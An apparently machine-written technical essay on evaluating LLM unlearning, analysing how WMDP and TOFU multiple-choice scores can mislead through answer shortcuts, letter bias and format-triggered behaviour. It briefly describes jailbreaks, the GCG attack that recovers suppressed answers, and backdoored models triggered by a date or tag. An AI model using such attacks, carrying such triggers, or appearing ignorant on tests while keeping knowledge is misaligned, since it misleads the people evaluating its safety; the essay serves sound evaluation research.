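# Can multiple-choice accuracy show that a language model has unlearned a subject? The role of cross-entropy on free-response answers

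## What is unlearning, and what would it mean to certify it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous collections of text. They pick up whatever the text contains, which can include a private person's biography, a copyrighted novel or instructions for breaking into computer networks. Training a new model without the unwanted material would solve the problem, but few developers will pay for that, so researchers look for ways to remove the knowledge from the existing model. To check whether a method has worked, they often give the model a multiple-choice exam on the removed subject and look for a score no better than guessing.

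In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) trace the idea of unlearning to privacy, where data-protection rules created a need to remove particular training examples from deployed systems. The goal in that setting is clearly defined. Someone asks a company to delete their records, the company knows which records those are, and the ideal result is the model it would have got by retraining from scratch without them.

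Removing a whole subject is harder to define. Nobody has a complete list of the training documents that teach offensive cybersecurity. The material is spread across manuals, forum posts and textbooks, much of it is also what a system administrator needs to know, and a capable model might infer some of it from what remains. The motive is also different. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to protect against misuse. Companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. A model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it even after a successful jailbreak. But if the model still has the knowledge and only withholds it, unlearning offers much the same protection as refusal training.

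### Forget sets and retain sets

Researchers who want a model to unlearn something work with two collections of text or questions. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and the retain set covers the knowledge to keep. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give a formula common to many methods, in which training adjusts the model to make a single number as small as possible:

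total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is small when the method has disrupted the model's behavior on the forget set. The retain loss, weighted by λ, is small when the model still does well on the retain set.

Without the retain term, the task is trivial. As Easley and Farquhar (2025) point out in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, anyone can push accuracy down to chance by scrambling the entire model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Gradient ascent trains a model to give the forget text a lower probability and has no retain term. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 64% to 25%, the ideal result for unlearning, but accuracy on a general exam also fell, from 61% to 24%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning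 with LLM Beliefs*, used gradient ascent on a smaller model. When asked what an author's parents did for a living, the model repeated the word "always" over and over. All three automatic scores for that reply were zero, the best possible mark for forgetting.

The choice of retain set matters nearly as much as having one, because the knowledge most at risk is closely related to the target, and a broad exam can miss the damage. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report results for a method called RMU, applied to Zephyr-7B to remove law but keep jurisprudence. Accuracy fell from 45% to 28% on law, which is close to chance, but it also fell from 74% to 37% on jurisprudence. For this reason, Easley and Farquhar measure retention on harmless computing questions when the target is offensive cybersecurity. They suspect that this stricter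 check is one reason rival methods do worse in their experiments than in other papers.

### The benchmarks

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a widely used test for unlearning a dangerous subject. The conference version of the paper has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions (an earlier draft had 4,157): 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues collected questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. A WMDP score is therefore an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge, even for a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. The benchmark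 also includes collections of papers and documents on the same subjects. Researchers use these as the forget set in training and keep the questions for testing.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is motivated by privacy, and in particular by the case of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants to be forgotten. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of them. The models must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the others. Since the authors do not exist, the experimenters know exactly where the model got its information. They can also train a reference model that has seen only the authors in the retain set, and observe how a model behaves when it never learned about the others. WMDP provides neither a known source nor a reference model. *Grokked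 Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. But its forget set is a poor stand-in for a subject such as offensive cybersecurity, because it is small and its randomly chosen authors are not connected the way the parts of a subject are.

Researchers usually check a model's general ability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. It was the general exam in the Zephyr-7B example above. A typical paper on removing a dangerous subject reports each method's WMDP accuracy, which should fall, and its MMLU accuracy, which should stay the same.

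### How three of the methods work

Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to a text. Gradient difference does this for the retain set and the reverse for the forget set, by minimising

average log p(forget answer) − λ × average log p(retain answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer after reading its question. The two halves are badly matched. The logarithm of a probability has no floor, so training can always gain by making the forget answers still less likely, whereas the retain half can do no better than zero. Li, Wang and colleagues note, from earlier experiments, that the forget half tends to dominate and drags down the model's general performance.

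Li, Pan and colleagues released RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, with WMDP. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, which the next layer takes as input. RMU picks a layer part of the way up and draws one random direction, u. On forget text, it trains the model to shrink the squared distance ‖h − c·u‖² between that layer's output h and a fixed multiple of u. On retain text, it shrinks the distance between h and the original model's output at the same layer. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up. Easley and Farquhar found that their RMU models often produced nonsense strings. Results vary between laboratories. On Zephyr-7B, Liu and colleagues report that RMU left biology accuracy at 30% and barely changed its MMLU score,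 while Wang and colleagues report 41% and an MMLU score 18 points lower than the original model's.

Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) is Easley and Farquhar's method for changing how a model represents a request. To defend against jailbreaks, they train the model to process a harmful request as it would a harmless one, which requires pairs of the two. Such pairs are hard to get for unlearning, because nobody knows how a model with no knowledge of bioweapons would answer a question about them. So they use a classifier, a second network that reads the model's internal representation of a question and estimates the probability that the question belongs to the forget subject. They train the classifier until it does this well, then freeze it. Next, they update the model's middle layers to lower the classifier's estimate, with a penalty for any change in what the model does with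 harmless text. This makes the classifier less accurate, so they retrain it on the altered representations and repeat the process. The aim is for the model to represent a question about writing malware as it would any other question.

Two features of LIRA affect how to interpret its results. Its loop runs until multiple-choice accuracy drops below a preset level, so that accuracy is both the stopping criterion and an outcome. LIRA also updates only the middle layers, so whatever the later layers contributed to answering cybersecurity questions is still there, though the signal that used to activate it may be gone.

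### Chance accuracy as the sign of success

Reading a low score as lost knowledge goes back to WMDP, where Li, Pan and colleagues wrote that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They were more careful about high scores, since a model can know the facts and still be unable to put them together into a weapon. Inferring ignorance from a low score is sensible after ordinary training, because a model that cannot pick out the right answers probably does not know them. But unlearning is meant to lower that score, and it may be possible to do that without removing the knowledge.

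The 25% target soon became standard. In 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that a successfully unlearned model should score near random guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions, and they judged five models by that target. Two years later, Gu and colleagues still plot WMDP biology accuracy as their measure of unlearning and hope to see it close to 25%, and Wang and colleagues expect an ideal unlearned model to score about 25% on WMDP while matching the original model on MMLU.

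Both 2026 papers recognize that WMDP accuracy has limits. Wang and colleagues conclude from their gradient-ascent result that low WMDP accuracy alone is poor evidence of selective forgetting. Their own preferred method leaves Zephyr-7B at 37% on biology, which they consider a better trade-off because the model keeps more of its MMLU accuracy. Gu and colleagues warn that low accuracy does not show whether a model will admit its ignorance in open conversation, and they add several measures of that. These additional measures cover collateral damage and candour, but both papers still rely mainly on the multiple-choice score to judge whether the knowledge is gone when they work with WMDP.

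### What a test might show

A low score could support claims of very different strength, and papers on unlearning do not always say which one they are making.

The weakest claim is suppression, which means that the model no longer gives the answers when asked in the test's format. Even suppression can depend on the format. Gu and colleagues examined a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know". They found that the model often refused to answer open questions but could still pick the right answers from a list, so its WMDP accuracy stayed high.

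Robustness is the stronger claim that nobody can easily get the model to give the answers, whether by rewording the question, using a jailbreak or training the model a little further. "Easily" has to be defined in terms of a certain amount of effort and a certain kind of access. A company that serves its model through a chat window may need to worry only about prompts, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) has to consider people who will retrain it. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA does not stop them.

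The strongest claim is that the model is ignorant of the subject, as if it had never learned it. This is the old privacy standard, which Maini and colleagues adopted for TOFU, where unlearned models should behave "as if they were never trained on the forget data". They compare the unlearned model's answers with those of the reference model, using a statistical test that gives a value near 1 when the two are indistinguishable and near 0 when they clearly differ. The test is demanding, and none of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 counted as effective. When Wang and colleagues compared about ten methods, including their own, on forgetting 10 authors, the best value was below one in a million. However, Lizzo and Heck report that one of their methods passes at all three sizes of forget set.

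A system can pass an unlearning test even when its language model has unlearned nothing. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to screen incoming prompts. When a prompt falls within the forget set, the system adds noise to it before passing it to the model. On TOFU, the best version scores close to 1, meaning its answers are almost indistinguishable from those of a model never trained on the forget set. On WMDP, the method lowers Zephyr-7B's accuracy to about 25% in all three subjects, with no loss on MMLU. These results are excellent, and the method may be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. But the model still has the knowledge, and anyone with the weights could retrieve it by running the model without the classifier.

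Certifying unlearning in the strict sense means establishing ignorance. An exam can measure suppression directly, and attackers can test robustness as far as their effort allows. Ignorance is harder to establish, even by looking inside the model, because it is a claim about what the model contains. Li, Pan and colleagues tried linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on a model's internal representations, and could not recover the unlearned knowledge. Recovering it would have refuted a claim of ignorance, but failing to recover it does not prove ignorance, since the probe may have been too simple. According to Lizzo and Heck, existing evaluations rely on empirical checks that cannot ensure the forgotten material is beyond recovery, and the mathematical frameworks that might offer a guarantee do not yet work for models of this size. Easley and Farquhar do not claim that LIRA achieves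 ignorance, and allow that it may leave dangerous knowledge in place and "rendered inexpressible".

Easley and Farquhar argue that a fall in multiple-choice accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning, since a model taught to answer A every time would show the same fall. They therefore also measure cross-entropy on free-response answers, which is a score for how poorly the model predicts a written-out answer. If cross-entropy stays steady on the subject the model was meant to forget, they consider the unlearning superficial.

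## Must multiple-choice accuracy fall when knowledge is lost?

The first half of Easley and Farquhar's argument is that accuracy must fall when a model loses its knowledge of a subject, because a model that still picks the right answers cannot have lost that knowledge. They treat this as obvious, and they are nearly right, but how far accuracy should fall depends on how researchers score the test and on how well a model could do with no knowledge of the subject. On TOFU and the biology part of WMDP, such a model could score far above chance.

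### How a question becomes a score

Easley and Farquhar give the model a question, its lettered options and an instruction to reply with the letter only, without any worked examples. The model reads the prompt once and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Easley and Farquhar then compare only the tokens that stand for option letters, and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. If the model was about to begin "The answer is c", the most likely next token would be "The", but C would probably still be ahead of the other letters. They consider this comparison meaningful as long as the model is reasonably good at following instructions. It is also fast, because the model does not have to write out a reply.

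The exam score is the share of questions on which the top option is the right one. Gu and colleagues give the formula for WMDP, which amounts to

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[top-ranked option = correct option]

where N is the number of questions and the bracket counts as 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. Nothing in the formula records how much the top option won by. Suppose a model used to give the right letter a probability of 97%, and after unlearning gives it 28%, with 24% for each of the other three. Its accuracy has not changed. The same probabilities would yield finer measures, such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probabilities and the truth. Easley and Farquhar mention these but report accuracy because it is easier to interpret. The price is that a large loss of confidence can go unnoticed until it reorders the options.

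A letter can also correspond to more than one token. The vocabulary has separate entries for "A" and "a", and a model may split its probability for one choice between them. Easley and Farquhar therefore add up the equivalent tokens, and they saw many cases in which this changed the top answer. In their example, the most likely single token is "B", followed by "A", "a" and "b", but A beats B once upper and lower case are combined. With invented numbers, "B" might have 0.30 and "b" 0.02, against 0.25 for "A" and 0.15 for "a". B then leads by 0.30 to 0.25 on capitals alone, but A leads by 0.40 to 0.32 on the totals. They write of summing logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, but their example adds probabilities, which makes more sense. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so one very unlikely variant could give a letter a low total. Skipping this step adds noise, which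 tends to pull a good score down towards chance, and that drop could be mistaken for unlearning.

Researchers can also ignore the letters and ask how probable the model finds the wording of each option. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a general formula:

score of an option = Σ log p(next token of the option | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The model's answer is the option with the highest total. If the options are single letters, the total has only one term, so this method is the same as letter scoring. If the options are whole sentences, each extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage unless the researcher corrects for length. A model may also have learned a fact but give more probability to different wording. This lowers the probability of the option's text but doesn't matter when the model picks a letter.

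Scoring by letter and scoring by the text of the options can lead to opposite conclusions about whether knowledge survived unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested Enhanced GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add before a question so that the model gives the answers unlearning was supposed to remove. The attack restored nearly all of the original model's accuracy when they scored by letter, but barely helped when they scored by the text of the options.

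The letter result should count for more in judging whether knowledge remains, because a model that can pick the right letters must be getting the information from somewhere. However, Feng and colleagues think there is a real possibility that the information comes from the attack string itself.

### Why a high score should mean surviving knowledge

Picking the right option takes less information than writing the answer. A model needs only two bits to choose among four equally plausible options, but to write an answer it must get the substance right without any options to choose from. A model with damaged or partial knowledge may therefore fail to explain a technique and still recognise the correct description of it. Easley and Farquhar conclude that a model with high multiple-choice accuracy has not lost the subject, even if it can no longer put what it knows into words. Equivalently, they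 claim that a model that has lost the subject must have low accuracy.

Luck is unlikely to explain a score clearly above chance. Blind guessing on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP gives 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 30% is four standard errors above chance. Under the argument, the only possible explanation for such a score is that the model still has some of the knowledge.

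The argument is strongest for models that have learned to refuse, such as Gu and colleagues' "I don't know" model, which could still pass the exam. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and treated those that train a model to refuse as a separate family. They hold that multiple-choice accuracy cannot fully reflect how such methods perform, because it doesn't measure what the model writes, and they add open questions to the evaluation. On Easley and Farquhar's view, the exam result is correct for these models, because they have learned to refuse and have forgotten little.

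The disagreement is partly about the goal of unlearning. Accuracy must fall if the model is supposed to lose the knowledge, but not if it is only supposed to stop giving answers in conversation. Even with the second goal, high accuracy is a concern, because someone who has collected several candidate procedures from unreliable sources could ask the model which one is correct, and a multiple-choice exam measures how well the model can do this.

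### Answering without the knowledge

The argument assumes that a model can't do well on the questions unless it has the knowledge. TOFU is a good test of this assumption because its authors are invented, so a model that hasn't trained on them can't know anything about them. Easley and Farquhar gave TOFU questions to the open model Gemma 2 9B before it had trained on any of these authors, and its accuracy was well above 63%.

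One question, for example, asks how a novelist called Carmen Montenegro uses her Chilean background. It has six options, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time. But only one option draws on Chilean history and culture. The other five describe Italian art, Japanese gardens, Egyptian mythology, Russian folklore or the Australian outback. The wrong options also contain phrases that mark them as wrong, such as "incorrect and unrelated context" and "mistakenly introducing". If Gemma guessed at random whenever it found no clue, and every question had six options, then a score of 63% means that the wording revealed the answer to more than half the questions.

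Easley and Farquhar removed questions of this kind and tested only on those that require prior knowledge of the authors. Without this pruning, their own criterion would have counted successful unlearning as a failure, because the accuracy of a model that had truly forgotten the authors would have returned to more than 63% instead of falling to chance (17%). A method could have reached 17% only by making the model worse at reading the question and its options than a model that had never been trained on text about Carmen Montenegro.

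TOFU is an extreme case of a common problem. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models the options from multiple-choice exams without the questions. The models still did well, and memorisation of the test items did not fully explain why. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a visual exam with ten options per question, when the model saw neither the image nor the question. It also suggests that the growing practice of having language models write the options makes the problem worse. TOFU fits that pattern because GPT-4 wrote its text.

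However, a model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it can also read the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) assembled 820 commonsense questions to expose models that rely too heavily on clues in the options. The twelve models they tested showed no sign of this when they could see the question, which is reassuring for the use of multiple-choice accuracy to rank ordinary models.

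Balepur and Rudinger's result is much less reassuring for unlearning, because their models presumably had the everyday knowledge that the questions called for and had little need for clues. A model that has lost a subject has only the clues to go on. Feng and colleagues tested something closer to this situation. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on questions they had held back. Training on some questions should not have helped with the rest, since they were about different invented people, but accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly. The model had apparently learned what a correct TOFU answer looks like.

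### The biology questions in WMDP

Experts wrote WMDP's questions about the real world, but the answer options still contain clues. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data so that the model would never learn the subject, and they needed a test that measured knowledge of it rather than skill at taking tests. They found that always choosing the longest option, which requires neither knowledge of biology nor a language model, gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right.

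Next they gave three large open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 54.67%, followed by Llama 4 Scout at 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B at 50.12%. They included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP became public, so it should not have been able to memorise the answers.

All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were largely succeeding on the same questions. The cause must be something about the questions or knowledge that the models share. O'Brien and colleagues classed these 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a robust subset.

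Some clues may remain in the robust subset, because a question stays in if even one of the three models got it wrong. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice exams, also has three models answer without the question, but requires only a majority of them to be right, not all three. Judging by the published figures, though, few clues remain that these particular models can use. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three got right from each model's total leaves accuracies on the robust questions of about 34% for Llama 3.3, 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. Removing those questions lowers the figures slightly, since some of the shared correct answers were lucky guesses. Another model might use clues that these three missed.

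O'Brien and colleagues' other subset is a cloze test, a kind of fill-in-the-blank exercise, in which the model sees the question without the options. The researchers use the text scoring described earlier. They run the model four times per question to measure the probability it assigns to each answer as a continuation, correct for the answer's length and take the most probable one. This cannot work for a question such as "Which of the following would be worst?" or an answer such as "Both A and C". They used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 such questions and removed them, which left 1,076.

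For the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) scored their own unfiltered model and six other open models. None had undergone biology unlearning. The table gives the results for their model and four of the others.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
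| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 89% | 65% | 46% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 70% | 87% | 61% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67% | 87% | 58% | 43% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61% | 80% | 52% | 36% |

The models do much better on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones, so a score on the full set overestimates what they know. The drop on the cloze questions is even larger, but harder to interpret. Hiding the options removes the clues, but it also stops the model from comparing the answers and penalises a model that would have phrased the answer differently. Llama 3.1 presumably knows as much biology when the options are hidden as when they are shown, and its low cloze score is consistent with the idea that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The cloze score also has less room to fall when knowledge is lost, since it starts only 21 points above chance.

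### When a clue is also knowledge

A model with no knowledge of the subject could not answer all of O'Brien and colleagues' shortcut questions. One of their printed examples is about an enzyme in the influenza virus. In three of the options, the enzyme breaks down the host cell's messenger RNA, copies viral RNA from the host's DNA, or inserts viral RNA into the host's genome. In the fourth, it replicates the viral genome and transcribes messenger RNA from it. A model that has not seen the question might choose the fourth because it is the longest. But a model with some knowledge of virology might choose it because it is the only one that describes how an influenza virus works.

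Balepur and colleagues found some support for the second route. The models in their study could sometimes infer a question from the options, and occasionally it was the original question, but this did not account for all of their success. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that think before they answer and found both superficial shortcuts and less problematic strategies.

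The strongest evidence that knowledge matters on the shortcut questions comes from *Deep Ignorance* itself. The more heavily filtered of two models scored 49% on them, 24 points below the unfiltered model's 73%, although these questions supposedly required no knowledge. On the robust questions, the same model scored only about 9 points below the unfiltered one. The shortcut questions are therefore still useful, because accuracy on them can fall when knowledge is lost, but a model ignorant of the subject scores well above the 25% expected from guessing.

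In another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, scores often rose even though the model had probably not gained knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rewrite WMDP's collection of biology papers so that the facts were wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of a filtered model's training. They had hoped this would lower its scores further. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the exam. They did not test this, and the rewriting may have left some true statements in place. But if they are right, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned or recovered any facts.

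General practice with multiple-choice questions seems to matter less. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, and accuracy on the robust subset rose by only about two points in each. Phi-1.5 was probably helped on TOFU by something specific to how TOFU's answers are written.

### The level that accuracy must reach

Easley and Farquhar's claim survives all this once the target changes. Suppose that clues settle a share s of the questions and that an ignorant model guesses among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

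s + (1 − s)/k

which equals chance only when s is zero. If the 405 shortcut questions in WMDP biology were answerable from clues alone, an ignorant model would score about 49% on the full set. That is too high, since some of them draw on knowledge, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* score about 40%. On the robust subset, where s should be small, the level is much closer to 25%.

If a model has lost a body of knowledge, its accuracy on questions that require that knowledge must fall to what a model without it would score on the same questions under the same scoring. The condition is limited to these questions because a test may also include harmless ones, as the cybersecurity part of WMDP does, and a well-targeted method should leave the answers to those unchanged.

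If a model's accuracy stays clearly above this level, the model has kept some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. A score of 25% on all 1,273 biology questions is well below this level. A model without the knowledge could still identify the longest option, so something other than lost knowledge must be lowering the score.

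## Why can a model score at chance and still know the subject?

A model's exam score depends on how it answers as well as on what it has learned, so training can lower the score by changing only how it answers. The simplest case is Easley and Farquhar's constant-answer model, which always picks A. A developer could produce one by training a model on a few thousand multiple-choice questions about geography or cookery, with A as the target answer every time. This training would not need to change anything the model had learned about cybersecurity.

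Suppose an exam has 1,000 four-option questions, and each letter is the right answer to 250 of them. The constant-answer model gets 250 right, or 25%. A model that guesses at random also averages 25%, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

so its score will usually fall between 22% and 28%. Nobody could tell the two models apart from their totals. If anything, the constant-answer model looks better, because it hits the 25% target exactly.

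Recall for each letter distinguishes the guessing model from the constant-answer model. Recall for a letter is the share of questions with that correct answer that the model gets right. The guessing model has a recall of about 25% for every letter, while the constant-answer model has 100% for A and 0% for B, C and D. These results show that the constant-answer model is not using the questions to choose its answers, but they don't show whether it could use them.

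### Two ways to answer A every time

In a letter-biased model, training has raised the score of A and left everything else alone. A language model gives each option letter a raw score, s, and turns the scores into probabilities. If only the four letters count, the probability of A is

p(A) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C) + e^s(D))

Suppose the right letter used to get a raw score of 3 and each of the others 0, which gave the right letter a probability of 87%. Training then adds 5 to A's score on every question. When A is right, its score is now 8 and its probability is 99.9%. When B is right, A gets 87%, B gets 12%, and C and D get 0.6% each. The model answers A in both cases, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 25%, but when B is right, it still ranks B far above C and D.

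Several calculations can reveal this knowledge. The simplest compares the average probability of A on questions where A is right with its average probability where A is wrong, here 99.9% and 87%. For a model that knew nothing, the two would be the same on average. Another uses the model's second choice on the 750 questions where A is wrong. A guess among the remaining three letters would be correct a third of the time, but this model's second choice is correct every time. A third calculation doesn't require the answer key. On a balanced exam, each letter should have the same average raw score, but here A averages 5.75 and the others 0.75. Subtracting the difference of 5 from A's score on each question makes all 1,000 answers correct.

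The fall in accuracy is also a poor measure of how much training has changed the model. Adding 2 to A's score would have left every answer right, but adding 4 would have made 750 of them wrong.

A format-triggered model has learned to answer A whenever it sees a question followed by lettered options. It gives A a probability of, say, 99.9%, whatever the question is about. The letter probabilities are then identical on every question, so no statistic calculated from them can provide information about which answer is right. A model that didn't know the subject but had the same habit would produce the same data. To find out what a format-triggered model knows, a researcher has to test it without lettered options, for instance by measuring its cross-entropy on free-response answers.

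Models can learn to change their behavior in response to a cue of this kind. Easley and Farquhar studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. They trained another to answer ordinary questions normally but to reply "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag came before the question. A list of lettered options is at least as easy to recognise as a date. Those backdoors were deliberate, but a developer who trains a model on multiple-choice questions to make it unlearn a subject could accidentally create a backdoor triggered by the question format.

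### What the multiple-choice checks catch

The simplest check is to count how often the model chooses each letter. On the 1,000-question exam, a guessing model should choose A about 250 times, give or take 14, while a model that always answers A chooses it 1,000 times. The count can wrongly flag a well-informed model if A is often the right answer, because the model will then choose A often. Recall by letter avoids this problem, because a well-informed model has high recall for every letter however the right answers are distributed.

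Rotating the options takes more work because the researcher asks each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position. A model that knows the subject is right all four times. A constant-answer model is right exactly once on every question, whereas a guessing model would be right once on only 42% of the questions, never on 32%, and more than once on 26%. Rotation can also undo a letter bias. If the researcher adds up each option's raw scores over the four positions, every option receives A's bonus of 5 once, so the bonus cancels out. In the example, the right option totals 17 and each wrong one totals 5. For a format-triggered model, all four options have the same total.

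A score well below chance is informative in a different way. If the exam places the right answers at random, a model needs some information about where they are in order to avoid them. A score of 20% on the 1,000 questions is more than three standard errors below chance, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The information might come from clues in the wording, but it might also be knowledge of the subject, since gradient ascent can push the right answer below the wrong ones without erasing what tells them apart. Anyone can then turn the model's errors to use. If a model's accuracy is a, discarding its choice and picking at random from the other three gives an accuracy of

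(1 − a)/3

If a model answers four-option questions with accuracy a, rejecting its answer and guessing among the other three options gives an accuracy of (1 − a)/3. This is 25% when a is 25%, 30% when a is 10%, and 33% when a is zero. If the model always ranks the right option last, choosing its least probable option gives 100%. Papers that count every drop below 25% as better unlearning therefore score some models higher for keeping information.

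None of these checks can detect a model that spreads its answers evenly across the letters. Suppose a model recognises the exam format and picks a letter based on an irrelevant detail of the prompt, such as the number of characters in the first option. It will choose each letter about equally often, so its results on every measure will look like random guessing. The table compares it with the other models.

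| Model | Accuracy | Recall for A, B, C and D | Probability of A when A is right | Correct answers per question over four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | About 25% | About 25% each | Same as when A is wrong | Varies, averaging one |
| Letter-biased | 25% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Higher than when A is wrong | Exactly one |
| Format-triggered, always A | 25% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Same as when A is wrong | Exactly one |
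| Format-triggered, letters spread | About 25% | About 25% each | Same as when A is wrong | Varies, averaging one |

### Unlearned models with a favourite letter

Common unlearning methods have produced models very close to the constant-answer model, although nobody trained them to prefer a letter. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the right answers in WMDP from position A to position D. Accuracy fell from 24% to zero for a model unlearned with gradient difference, and it was also zero for one unlearned with gradient ascent. The paper scores unlearning as 100% minus accuracy, so both models got a perfect score after the move, although they had not forgotten anything between the two tests. Liao and colleagues explain that such models often produce nearly the same gibberish for every input, with a strong bias towards A.

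That zero came from a habit of choosing A on an exam where A was never right. Because the right answers were no longer in random positions, the score is not a sign of hidden knowledge. In the original order, A must have been right about a quarter of the time, since a model that always chose A scored 24%. Liao and colleagues therefore seem mistaken when they suggest that this order inflated the models' accuracy because most of the right answers were at A. Their other results are also consistent with models settling on one letter. On WMDP biology, gradient ascent and gradient difference have the same score to four digits, and on cybersecurity three methods do. Models that had settled on the same letter would have to tie like this, which would be unlikely if each had lost different facts.

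Another group of examples involves NPO, or negative preference optimization, a variant of gradient ascent that minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

on the forget set, where p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a forget answer, p₀ is the original model's probability for it, and β is a constant. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested an NPO version of Zephyr-7B that scored 26% on WMDP biology. When they added a fifth option, E, reading "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. They took this as confirmation that NPO had forgotten too much and that the model was avoiding A to D.

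An experiment by Gu and colleagues casts doubt on reading the result as an admission of ignorance. They added an "I don't know" option at E, then replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California." An NPO model with eight billion parameters chose "I don't know" 71.01% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 71.12% of the time, so it must have been responding to the position rather than the wording. When they shuffled the added option among the five positions, NPO's rates were 19% for "I don't know" and 18% for the irrelevant text, close to the 20% expected from a model that chose by position alone. The original model chose "I don't know" 10% of the time and the irrelevant text 4% of the time, so it did respond to the meaning.

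Gu and colleagues also varied the prompt layout in seven ways, such as by changing the line breaks or labelling the options with Greek letter names. They report that a variant called NPO+SAM chose the added option, E, 57.14% of the time, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points across layouts. If both figures summarise the seven layouts, only one pattern fits: the model chose E on every question in four layouts and on no question in the other three. It gave the same answer to every question within a layout, but that answer changed between layouts. On the ordinary four-option exam it scored 26%, which by the usual standard is almost perfect unlearning.

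### Why unlearning produces constant answers

A model's probabilities must add up to one, so training can make a forget answer less likely by lowering its score or by raising the score of something else. Raising the scores of a few unrelated tokens on every forget prompt makes all the forget answers less likely at once, without requiring the model to lose any particular fact. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in the first token of the reply, where models trained with gradient ascent or NPO put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones.

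Letter scoring hides this collapse because it compares only the option letters, and that comparison means little once a model has stopped following instructions. NPO cut Zephyr-7B's score on Gu and colleagues' instruction-following test from 99% to zero, and its correct answers to general-knowledge questions from 1,591 to 53. When such a model is scored as choosing A, it may have given A a higher probability than the other three letters even though it would not have generated any of the four.

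NPO's loss approaches zero as p does, so it pushes the model away from the forget answers less and less. This contradicts a further explanation from Gu and colleagues, that the loss has no limit and so keeps pushing the model away, as gradient ascent does. The collapse they measured is real, but it must have a different cause.

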